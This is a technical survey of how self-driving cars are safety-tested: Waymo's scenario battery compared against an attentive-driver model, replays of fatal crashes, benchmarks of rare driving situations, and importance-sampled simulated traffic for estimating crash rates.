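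Engineers sort the scenarios into safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. One group, for vehicles cutting across at right angles, contains left turns, right turns and cars driving straight through. There were 35 such groups for San Francisco and Phoenix, plus two broad ones, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's car must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in all 37 groups, a total of 74 comparisons, so a strong result with cars can't make up for a weak one with cyclists.

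Kusano and colleagues don't require the car to match NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON benefits from its three attempts. The choice of groups therefore affects how strict the test is. In the group for vehicles cutting across, the car could do worse than NIEON on left turns and still pass by doing better when the other car drives straight through.

### Choosing scenarios that separate good driving from poor

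A scenario helps this comparison only if a better driver would avoid the crash and a worse one wouldn't. Waymo checks each safety group for this without using its own car's results. Engineers run NIEON several times with its response time shifted by fixed amounts, then use a z-test to estimate whether the crash rates differ by more than chance would explain. If faster and slower versions of NIEON crash about equally often, the engineers add scenarios to the group.

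Suppose, with invented numbers, that NIEON crashes in 20 of a group's 100 scenarios and a slower version crashes in 26. The test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation expected from chance:

z = (0.26 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 1.5

A common cut-off for z is 1.96, so this group isn't enough to reliably tell the two drivers apart. With 400 scenarios in the same mix, z would be 3 and the group would pass.

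The extra scenarios have to be of the right difficulty. If the engineers added 300 that both versions easily avoid, the crashes would stay at 20 and 26, now out of 400 scenarios, and z would fall to 1.4. If they added 300 that neither version could avoid, z would fall to 0.75. The engineers therefore concentrate on cases where a slightly faster response changes the outcome, rather than oversampling those that are too easy or unavoidable.

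Kusano and colleagues add that more cases of either kind wouldn't change the verdict, because the car and NIEON would have the same outcome in them. For easy cases, this assumes that the car can also avoid the crashes an attentive human would easily avoid. That assumption often fails in corner cases such as the white trailer against a bright sky, and a battery that concentrates on split-second reactions would contain few of them. They acknowledge that the car might crash in situations NIEON could easily avoid, and leave these to Waymo's other tests.

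### The result in San Francisco and Phoenix

The finished battery held more than 13,000 scenarios. In 48% of them, the possible conflict was with a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 52% it was with a vehicle. Waymo's software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injury events.

The paper reports the pass but not the number of collisions for either driver, so readers can't tell how wide the margins were. If the car were exactly as good as NIEON, it would probably fall behind in some of the 74 comparisons by chance. Passing all of them suggests either that the car was clearly better in most groups or that the test allowed small deficits. Kusano and colleagues describe the requirement both as "as good or better" and as "comparable or better", without defining "comparable".

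The simulator's results also vary somewhat between runs, because its software modules don't always exchange information in the same order. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, 95% of the changes in a group's collision score were no larger than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, or about six collisions in an average group of about 370. A change that size matters little if the car is far ahead of NIEON, but it could reverse a narrow result.

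Waymo also checked the battery against its road tests. Engineers reviewed 419 events in which a test driver took over and simulation showed that the car, as responder, would otherwise have crashed. The battery had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't thought of. They had already identified vehicles pulling out of street parking as one of the main differences between San Francisco and Chandler, so even a category they knew to be important was far from complete.

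Kusano and colleagues conclude that the battery already covered most such conflicts, and they added scenarios for the rest. They argue that repeating this process makes the set converge on a representative sample of the conflicts in an area. A series of reviews, each finding a smaller share of uncovered events, would be good evidence for that. The paper reports only one review, and one uncovered event in four is a large gap for a database that Waymo credits with "comprehensive coverage of hazardous situations". The share also depends on how engineers define a match, since a broad category such as "car leaves driveway" would have covered many of the 46.

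When Waymo compared its new software with the previous version, the new version had more collisions in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. NIEON takes over from whatever the car was doing before the emergency, so the new behaviour also changed when NIEON began to respond. Compared with NIEON, the difference was a single collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the software still met the criteria. That may well have been right, but it relied on the engineers' judgement of what good driving looks like, because the old software had the better score.

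### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues made the same comparison using real crashes. They collected records of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then replaced one of the people involved with a simulated Waymo car. They excluded road users whom a minivan couldn't replace, such as pedestrians, and crashes on roads outside the ODD. That left 72 crashes, in which the car could replace 52 initiators and 39 responders.

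As the initiator, the car avoided all 52 crashes because it didn't make the original driver's mistake. As the responder, it avoided 20 of 39 through ordinary careful driving, for example by slowing early for a car edging into a junction. In three others, a vehicle hit it from behind, which neither careful driving nor an emergency manoeuvre could prevent. The remaining 16 required urgent braking or steering, and the study compared the car with NIEON only in these.

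| Outcome in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other intersection crashes avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

All six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid involved someone turning left across its path. In three of them, NIEON hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo's car avoided two of the six and reduced the risk of injury in the other four, mainly because it responded earlier.

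The results support the claim that the car reacts well in severe crashes, and that a driver as attentive as NIEON would have prevented many deaths. They are much weaker evidence that the car is better than NIEON, because there were only two cases where one crashed and the other didn't. If the two were equally good, Waymo's car would still do better in both cases a quarter of the time. Ten years of fatal crashes in one city yielded only 16 usable tests, which is one reason Waymo has to build most of its scenarios itself.

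The reconstructions are also incomplete. Police files varied in detail, and the researchers used a single version of each crash, mostly without the surrounding traffic that might have blocked an escape route. All the original crashes involved human drivers, so none began with a mistake that only a computer would make.

In one case, NIEON's simulated crash was slightly more dangerous than the real one. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's car approached at the limit, so NIEON had to start its response from that speed and couldn't slow to the original driver's impact speed in time.

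### What the score leaves out

That case reflects the battery's general design, in which NIEON starts each emergency with the same speed and position as the car. The battery therefore compares only what happens from then on. If the car drove too fast past a school, NIEON would begin the emergency at the same excessive speed, and the two might crash equally often. Yet in the Chandler study, careful driving before any emergency prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable responder crashes, more than emergency manoeuvres did. Scanlon and colleagues say that assessing such driving would require a separate model of how a good driver stays out of conflicts. ReD could in principle supply one, since it can model early caution.

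Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, that simulated scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't fully assess good driving. Waymo's battery also doesn't assess secondary collisions, such as an uninvolved driver hitting the car after it brakes hard for a pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues exclude these collisions because simulating them would require estimating how other drivers would behave. As a result, braking harder than necessary can improve the car's score without any penalty for the risk of being hit from behind.

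The battery can't give a crash rate either, because its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. Suppose a car crashes in 5% of its cut-in scenarios and in 20% of scenarios where someone steps out of a crowd. If a million miles of driving brought 100 such cut-ins and one such pedestrian, the car would have about 5 crashes. If the frequencies were reversed, it would have about 20, with the same test results. The engineers also choose scenarios near the limit of what NIEON can avoid, so even with the right mix of conflicts, the crash rate in the battery would be far higher than on the road. Kusano and colleagues say their aim was to check that the car can handle each relevant kind of conflict, including rare kinds that a frequency-weighted average would hide, rather than to estimate a crash rate.

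A more serious problem is that Waymo builds the car, writes the scenarios, sets NIEON's response time and decides what counts as a pass. It has reasons for these choices, and it says it makes the targets stricter over time. But the scenario database is private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests with a faster NIEON or look for missing conflicts. Engineers can also use the battery to test individual software changes during development, so they may have adjusted the software until it handled the same scenarios that later determine whether it passes. The paper describes no separate set kept back for the final evaluation.

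Independent testing would address part of this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed only 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and had a crash rate about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The study shows that an outside tester can find previously unknown dangerous scenarios and publish a clear failure with figures, though its results are not evidence about Waymo's cars.

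Waymo answers most of these objections by saying that the battery was meant to be used alongside other methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents it as one of several scenario-based programmes. Kusano and colleagues assign equipment faults and unforeseen situations to other methods, including hazard analysis and large simulations based on recorded driving. They also defend keeping the set of scenarios fixed. A test that kept searching for the software's weak points might find more failures, but engineers would struggle to compare releases tested on different scenarios.

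This division of work is sensible, and a battery that tried to cover everything would probably be worse at measuring emergency responses. But the case for removing the driver then depends heavily on results that the paper doesn't report. Interviews at several companies suggest that this is common in the industry. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) found that companies use a mixture of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement to decide whether to move to the next stage or accept a system, with no universal threshold.

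## Rare cases mined from driving logs, and the public benchmarks built from them

When Waymo checked its battery against its own road tests, a quarter of the conflicts in those tests had no matching scenario in the battery. Developers look for gaps like these in their driving logs, which can run to millions of hours. Nearly all of that time is uneventful, so software has to pick out the few minutes that a person should review. Since 2025, developers and universities have also published collections of clips like these, which researchers use to compare driving models.

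### Searching the logs

The easiest way to find rare cases in driving logs is to use a trigger, a rule that flags moments such as hard braking, a sharp swerve or a test driver taking the wheel. Triggers miss hazards that nobody reacted to. For example, if a car passes a child at the kerb without slowing, there is no hard braking to flag.

More elaborate rules use the labels that perception software adds to a recording, such as each object's type, position and likely path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used such labels to look for cyclists losing control, people in uniform directing traffic, cars cutting across the lane and many other situations. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original distance.

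These rules find only the cases someone wrote them for, and they depend on the labelling software recognising the objects. Text and image search can find some of the cases they miss. A vision-language model, an AI model trained on images together with text, turns each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. Clips with similar content get similar embeddings, so an engineer can type "sofa on the motorway" and retrieve the closest matches, or start from one clip and search for others like it. The engineer still has to think of the rare case or already have an example of it.

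A vision-language model can also grade every clip without anyone naming an object first. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset that the robotaxi developer Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, built this way. They cut Motional's logs, which its engineers had already filtered, into 30-second clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to grade each clip's difficulty from 1, for ordinary driving, to 10, for very rare or demanding situations. It also labelled each clip by type, such as roadworks or poor visibility.

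An odd object counts only if it changes what the car does. Someone in a dinosaur costume would count if the car had to wait for them at a crossing, but not if they were on the pavement. Clips graded 5 or above went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The experts then marked the moment when the car had to decide, and kept the ten seconds before and after it.

That 81.72% measures only false alarms, because the experts received only clips graded 5 or above. It doesn't measure how many hard cases Gemini graded as easy, which may well include hazards visible only from a side camera. The behaviour rule keeps out clips that are merely visually striking, but it also excludes cases where the car should carry on, such as driving through a cloud of steam. A test battery needs some of those cases to catch needless braking.

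### Mobileye's case against simply adding data

Finding rare clips helps only if the developer can use them to improve the car. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that adding them to an ever larger pool of training data is too slow. The two write for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their article also promotes the company's alternative.

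Their argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's error falls as its training data grows. The error is roughly proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of examples and α is typically below 0.1. If α is 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10^4, requires (10^4)^(1/0.1), or 10^40, times as many examples and a similar increase in model size.

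Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute the small exponent to the long tail combined with uncertainty about the right answer, since a recording contains only one of several good ways to drive. If the kth most common type of situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k^β, they derive

α = (β − 1) / 2β.

With β = 1.25, α is 0.1. With β = 2, as in the earlier illustration where frequencies fall as 1/k², α is 0.25 and the same improvement takes 10^16 times as much data. If repairs are also perfect, as that illustration assumed, the exponent is 0.5 and the improvement takes 10^8 times as much data. The 10^40 figure therefore depends heavily on a slope that nobody has measured well for driving. But even 100 million times as much data is far more than a developer could collect by waiting.

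They also object to training on average error, because a very rare scenario barely affects the average even if the car fails every time. Their example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. They propose finding the type of scenario with the highest average error across many variations, training on that, and repeating. Averaging across variations avoids wasting effort on a single freak or mislabelled recording.

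Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes an in-house tool, Meteor, that separates finding a failure from repairing it. An AI agent examines the current software's errors and proposes a cause. In one example, the software seemed to recognise a person only when the head, torso and legs were all visible. The agent then searched for "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person", and ran the software on the clips it found. If the error on those clips is well above average, the agent accepts the explanation and passes the clips on for training. When real examples run out, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial video of the same failure with different weather, lighting and obstacles.

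This is an attempt to make each repair cover a whole family of hazards, which was the main point in dispute over Koopman's arithmetic. Mobileye's two articles describe the method but give no error rates before and after a repair, so they are evidence of how the company works but not of how well. Meteor also does not address what Mobileye calls black swans, combinations of conditions too unusual to train for. It could also miss a weakness that has no simple description, because an error counts as reproducible only if the agent can name the scenario that causes it.

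Developers disagree about how far such a search can go. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail of rare cases huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Kannan (2026), Motional's vice president of autonomy technology, considers it impossible to think of every edge case and prepare for it. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, he hopes instead for models that can reason about unfamiliar scenes.

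### What counts as long tail

Public benchmarks let researchers test that hope. The older ones contain mostly ordinary driving, and the best models now do very well on them. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first model to outscore the human driver on the main test of NAVSIM v1, a widely used older benchmark. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the same test as largely saturated, with top scores above 90 out of 100.

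Waymo's WOD-E2E, Motional's nuReasoning and KITScenes LongTail concentrate on rare situations instead. A group led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its partner, the FZI research centre, recorded KITScenes LongTail over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*).

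| Benchmark | Size | What counts as long tail |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Situations that match Waymo's search criteria and pass human review |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | Clips graded 5 or more out of 10 in which something unusual changes the car's behaviour |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Roadworks, bad weather, closures and accidents, plus whatever is uncommon in an older dataset |

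These definitions cover very different situations. Wagner and colleagues used nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, as their standard of normal driving. They ranked its situations by frequency and counted any outside the most common 80% as long tail. Night driving qualifies because about 88% of nuScenes was recorded by day. Overtaking at over 100 km/h qualifies because the cars in nuScenes never exceeded about 60 km/h. Both are routine for many human drivers. Their own dataset also deliberately includes some ordinary driving at junctions, to test whether models follow instructions.

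Waymo's definition looks stricter. Xu and colleagues report that their scenarios, all kinds combined, make up less than 0.03% of miles driven. If the clips the reviewers kept were 20 seconds long and driven at 25 mph, there would be one about every 430 miles, and the average American driver would meet one every two weeks. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a public contest on this dataset, gives 0.003%, ten times lower, without explaining the difference. Some situations in the set are surely much rarer than either figure, but most of the set probably consists of awkward moments that an experienced driver has handled many times, rather than hazards that come up once in millions of miles.

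The size of the dataset is also unclear. Xu and colleagues put it at about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds total 22.3 hours, which is the figure Huang and colleagues use. Motional's clips total about 105 hours, which Kannan says the company selected from 10,000 hours of driving. That is about 1%, but because of the earlier filtering, this percentage doesn't measure how often rare cases occur either.

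Huang and colleagues' planning model scored 52.63 out of 100 on nuReasoning when trained on ordinary driving from NAVSIM, against 64.98 when trained on nuReasoning itself. On NAVSIM, a model trained on nuReasoning scored 72.73, against 81.95 for one trained on NAVSIM. Training on either kind of driving carried over only partly to the other, though the datasets also use different sensors and routes, which may explain part of the gap.

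### How Waymo scores a path

WOD-E2E tests end-to-end models, which produce a path for the car directly from camera images. Each model receives the images, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and must propose a path for the next five seconds.

The simplest way to score a model's path is to measure its distance from the one the car took. This penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the original driver passed on the right, even if both were safe. Waymo therefore used a computer model to generate up to 64 possible paths for each scene, and trained raters chose and scored three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or poor progress, with further deductions for combined faults.

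A model's path gets the same rating as one of these three if it stays close enough to it. For a car that starts at 25 mph or more, the limits are 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds. After five seconds, they are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At lower speeds they shrink, to as little as half. Outside the limits, the score is

rating × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one after three seconds would score 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, at that point. The scoring program takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4. The overall result, called the rater feedback score, averages the eleven scenario categories equally.

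The floor of 4 inflates scores. A path that hits a cyclist can score 4, and so can a safe path that is far from all three rated ones. The maximum is also below 10, because the raters gave some of the best paths only 6. Waymo made the 7.2-metre allowance generous because depth is hard to judge from camera images, but that is longer than most cars. A car could therefore get the same score for stopping on a pedestrian crossing as for stopping in front of it.

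### The leading scores

In the 2025 contest, the best model with a published description, Poutine, scored 7.986. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open. Waymo keeps the answers to the 1,505 test segments secret and allows only six submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

The highest published score is now 8.135, which *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model by the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. The researchers added a controller that adjusts how strongly this reasoning influences the path. *GGDriver* (2026), which doesn't use a language model, reached 8.110 in November. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079 and *SWIFT* (2026) 8.005.

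The top score has risen by only 0.15 points since the 2025 contest. The two leaders differ by 0.025, about as much as the winning controller's score varied between successive training stages on a smaller set of scenes, so their order means little. In the best result reported in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026), 70.7% of paths on Waymo's validation set fell within the limits around a rated path, so by this measure even a strong model strays from every rated path in about three scenes out of ten.

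Scores by category are more informative than overall scores. GGDriver scored 8.77 around roadworks and 7.85 with cyclists. The hardest category appears to be "Spotlight", a set of unusual scenes that Waymo picked by hand with help from Gemini. The best Spotlight score in DriveMA's comparison was 7.25, from a version that scored 8.06 overall. A developer can use these differences to decide where to collect more data.

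Some of the progress may come from learning the scoring rule. Poutine's developers used the rater feedback score as the reward in training, and GGDriver learned to rank its candidate paths by that score. Xu and colleagues recommend training towards the score, which makes sense if it reliably measures good driving. Their main evidence for its reliability is that one model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave the model relevant training data, more cameras and more computation. This evidence is weak because a score can rise with these improvements and still fail to penalize dangerous paths.

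### Threats behind a good score

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, used a method called FluidTest to look for such paths. They chose 151 scenes from WOD-E2E's validation set, excluding scenes with an uncertain future, a trivial solution or faulty camera data. People then compared each model's path with the human expert's and judged whether the difference introduced a new danger.

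Sun and colleagues drew 32 types of danger from California's driver handbook and used AI agents to sort the dangers into these types. One agent proposed the types that might apply, another checked them against the images using fixed decision steps, and a third looked for inconsistencies. Human reviewers decided the cases that the agents left unresolved.

| | Poutine | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the expert's path over five seconds | 2.44 m | 2.62 m |
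| Paths with any added threat | 65% | 51% |
| Paths with a collision-related threat | 17% | 9% |
| Paths with a driving-quality threat | 33% | 29% |

Poutine stayed closer to the expert on average than RAP, another leading research model, but added threats more often. A small deviation towards a cyclist can be much worse than a large one into an empty lane. The rater feedback score didn't reliably identify paths that added threats either. Of the highest-scoring paths, 40% still added a threat, although that group can't have been large, with only 151 scenes divided into ten bands.

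Sun and colleagues asked people to flag every plausible danger, including future ones, so these percentages aren't crash rates. The most common type of danger flagged was poor driving quality. The judgements were also difficult. Three researchers on the project gave the same answer in 79% of cases, while outside annotators were less consistent, partly because they struggled to picture the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. The team used its own reconstruction of Poutine because the developers hadn't released the original.

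FluidTest also uses the expert's path as the standard, so it can't reveal dangers that are also present in the expert's driving. Still, it provides strong evidence that a high score does not guarantee a safe path. If the collision-related figures are even roughly right, both models made serious errors in at least one scene in twelve.

### Stated reasons and driven paths

Many newer models write out what they see and what they intend to do. If those statements were reliable, engineers could use them to check why a car made a decision. Wagner and colleagues tested ten such models on KITScenes LongTail. They used a small language model to sort each written plan into four actions: one for steering and one for speed in the first three seconds, and the same for the last two. They then compared these actions with the path the driving model produced.

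In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one of the four actions differed between the model's written plan and the path it produced. For example, a model's written plan might be to slow down and move left around a closed lane, while its path goes straight on at the same speed. General-purpose models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same mismatch when reasoning in Spanish or Chinese.

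To find out which version was better, Wagner and colleagues converted the written actions into a path using a simple model of how a car moves. They scored the results from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. The written plan produced a better average score for eight of the ten models. For AutoVLA, a research model for driving, the written plan won 86% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

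The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which had the best driving scores. Alpamayo 2 followed its written plan completely in only 14% of scenarios. When its plan and path scored differently, the plan scored higher only 38% of the time. Removing the reasoning barely changed its driving score, and the paths remained mostly sensible even when the researchers made the reasoning nonsensical. Alpamayo 2's average score of 5.06 is low partly because the scale is hard. Even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced them to the same simple commands.

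Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for auditing than people tend to assume, because it usually describes the better plan. That may be true of the weaker models, but with the best ones the car's path seems to depend little on the text, so an investigator shouldn't accept the text as an explanation of a crash.

Reasoning may be more useful during training. nuReasoning's clips come with written descriptions of the scene, the decision and the likely results of alternatives. Gemini drafted the decision explanations after being given the path the car really took, so they may rationalise the driver's choice rather than explain it, and human experts corrected the drafts. Huang and colleagues trained one model with these descriptions and one without, and scored both as follows:

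score = C × D × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver).

C is lower for paths that cause a collision, and D is lower for paths that leave the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a path that runs into a wall scores zero even if it is smooth and efficient.

The descriptions raised the score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, the best in the study, although the model wrote no reasoning during the test. A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2 and did no better. Alpamayo 1.5, which had no training on this dataset, scored 50.45. Much of its deficit came from driving less like Motional's drivers, which isn't necessarily unsafe. The best model still lost marks for collisions in at least 3.75% of clips. Motional is running a public contest on 1,000 unpublished scenarios, with winners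 due to be announced at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026.

### From a path to a drive

All three benchmarks are open-loop. Xu and colleagues chose this design because simulating camera images realistically costs too much. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop testing can't assess how a car interacts with others, recovers from an error or copes as small errors build up.

Waymo's choice of moment also makes the test easier. Waymo told its raters to pick a point at which the car had already begun to respond, and the model receives the car's previous four seconds of movement. A slight slowing in that record is a clue that something is wrong. Noticing a hazard in time is one of the hardest parts of handling a rare event, and the test doesn't fully measure this ability because the model is continuing a response that has already begun.

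The same designs look less capable in closed-loop tests. GGDriver completed only 45% of the 220 short simulated routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark. That was the best result in its comparison, and the simulator's artificial images may have made the task harder. Wagner and colleagues compared their own open-loop score with Bench2Drive results and found a correlation of 0.59, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop results. The correlation is strong enough to help choose between designs but too weak to predict how a particular car will drive.

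The paper reporting the leading WOD-E2E score also tested Alpamayo 1.5 in closed loop, in 300 ten-second reconstructions of real drives. Its controller reduced at-fault collisions from 13 to 7, so an approach that improved the open-loop score also helped here. But seven collisions in at most 50 minutes of simulated driving is about one every seven minutes. The model updated its path only every 2.5 seconds, which probably caused some of the collisions, and errors in the reconstructions may have caused others. Correcting for either would still leave a collision rate far above an ordinary human driver's.

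Like Waymo's battery, these benchmarks can't give a crash rate, because they don't weight situations by how often they occur on the road. WOD-E2E's score also doesn't distinguish a crash from a harmless detour.

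## Simulated traffic made more dangerous to measure crash rates

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed a way to measure a crash rate in simulation. They simulate ordinary traffic but make dangerous behaviour by other drivers thousands of times more common. Because they keep track of how often each situation occurs in ordinary traffic, they can then correct the crash count for the change.

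### Importance sampling

The correction comes from importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating how often rare events occur. Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur once per 100,000 miles of natural traffic, and the car under test crashes in 20% of them. The car then has 2 cut-in crashes per million miles, so a tester would need about 10 million miles of natural traffic to see 20 of them.

The tester can instead make the cut-in happen once every 10 miles, 10,000 times its real rate, and count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. In 1,000 miles, the car meets about 100 cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them. The weighted total is 20/10,000, or 0.002 crashes in 1,000 miles, which is again 2 per million miles. Both estimates have a margin of error of roughly ±44% because both come from about 20 crashes, but the second requires one ten-thousandth of the driving.

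More generally, let x stand for everything the other road users do in one simulated drive. P(x) is the probability of x in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. After n drives, the estimated chance of a crash per drive is

(1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where C is 1 if the drive ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The ratio P/q is the weight. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, the average of the estimates would equal the rate in natural traffic, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. This holds as long as q is above zero wherever P is above zero and a crash is possible. The altered traffic may make some crashes rarer, but it can't exclude any.

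An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose the same car has a software fault, unrelated to cut-ins, that causes one crash per million miles, so that its true rate is 3 per million. A test of 1,000 miles would reveal the fault less than once in 1,000 tests. The crash would then have a weight slightly above 1 and would push the estimate past 1,000 per million. In all other tests, the estimate would be about 2 per million. The estimates would average 3 per million over many tests, but the tester runs only one. Importance sampling therefore reduces the test miles needed to measure a danger only if the altered traffic makes that danger more common.

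### Changing one car at a time

A drive involves many vehicles, each making a new choice every moment, and the weight of the drive is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If the simulation changes many of them, the weights vary enormously, and a few drives with large weights dominate the estimate. Plain simulation works with any number of vehicles but hardly ever produces a crash. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches by altering the few choices most likely to cause a crash and leaving the rest natural, so that most of the ratios are exactly 1. This suits traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal crash injuries occurred in crashes with one or two vehicles.

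The researchers estimated the natural probabilities from two University of Michigan studies that had recorded people's everyday driving. They kept only highway driving on dry roads in daylight, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. For each arrangement of nearby cars, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking). The simulated drivers choose their actions with the same frequencies. Over about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, speeds and gaps between cars closely matched the recordings.

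To decide which vehicle to alter, the program gives each one a criticality score. It multiplies the natural probability of each action by the chance that the action would cause a crash, then adds up the results. In an invented example, one driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in sharply, and half of such cut-ins would cause a crash, which adds 0.00005 to that driver's score. Another driver has a 1 in 100 chance of braking hard, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops would cause a crash, which adds 0.00001. If no other action adds to either score, the program selects the first driver, even though hard braking is more likely than a cut-in. It might then raise the chance of a cut-in to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, the program multiplies the weight of the drive by 1/1,000, and otherwise by about 1.11.

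The program has to estimate the chance of a crash before it knows how the tested car will react, so it uses a stand-in for the car, called a surrogate model. A poor surrogate leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the wrong events common, so the test can miss a weakness for a very long time, as in the example of the software fault.

In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to correct the surrogate during the test. They train a neural network to predict where the surrogate fails, then update the network's predictions with results from the real system. They also draw a fixed share of the tests from natural situations, so that every failure will eventually turn up. But if that share is 10%, a failure that the network overlooks turns up only a tenth as often as in natural traffic. The test also changes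 from one car to the next, which Waymo avoids by keeping its battery fixed.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used handcrafted rules to decide when and how strongly to intervene. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make these decisions through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes its dangerous move.

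The network receives zero reward for a drive without a crash and a penalty for a crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. It therefore learns to make crashes with large weights more common in the test, which reduces their weights. This also reduces the noise in the estimate, because these crashes are its main source.

Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning fails, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In a separate trial, they had a network control the eight vehicles nearest a car and rewarded it for making that car crash. This filtering removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

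The study measured the gain by counting how many simulated drives it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting and length of drive | Drives in natural traffic | Drives in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
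| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The highest speed-ups, above 100,000 times, came from runs on test tracks with a real car among simulated vehicles.

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 altered drives but only 1.58 of every 10 million natural ones, so the average crash in an altered drive counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash. To check the weighting, the researchers also simulated 234 million natural drives, or about 58 million miles. The two methods agreed within their precision on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes, which is strong evidence that the weighting works. If a 2,000-fold speed-up applied generally, the 65 million miles needed to show a 20% improvement in reported crashes would fall to about 32,500.

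In one version of the training, the researchers let the network learn from drives that its own current policy had shaped. The number of crashes rose during training, which looked like success, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers could see the error because they had already measured that rate in natural traffic. A tester with a very safe car would usually lack that measurement, since the method is meant to avoid the natural driving needed to get it.

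### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

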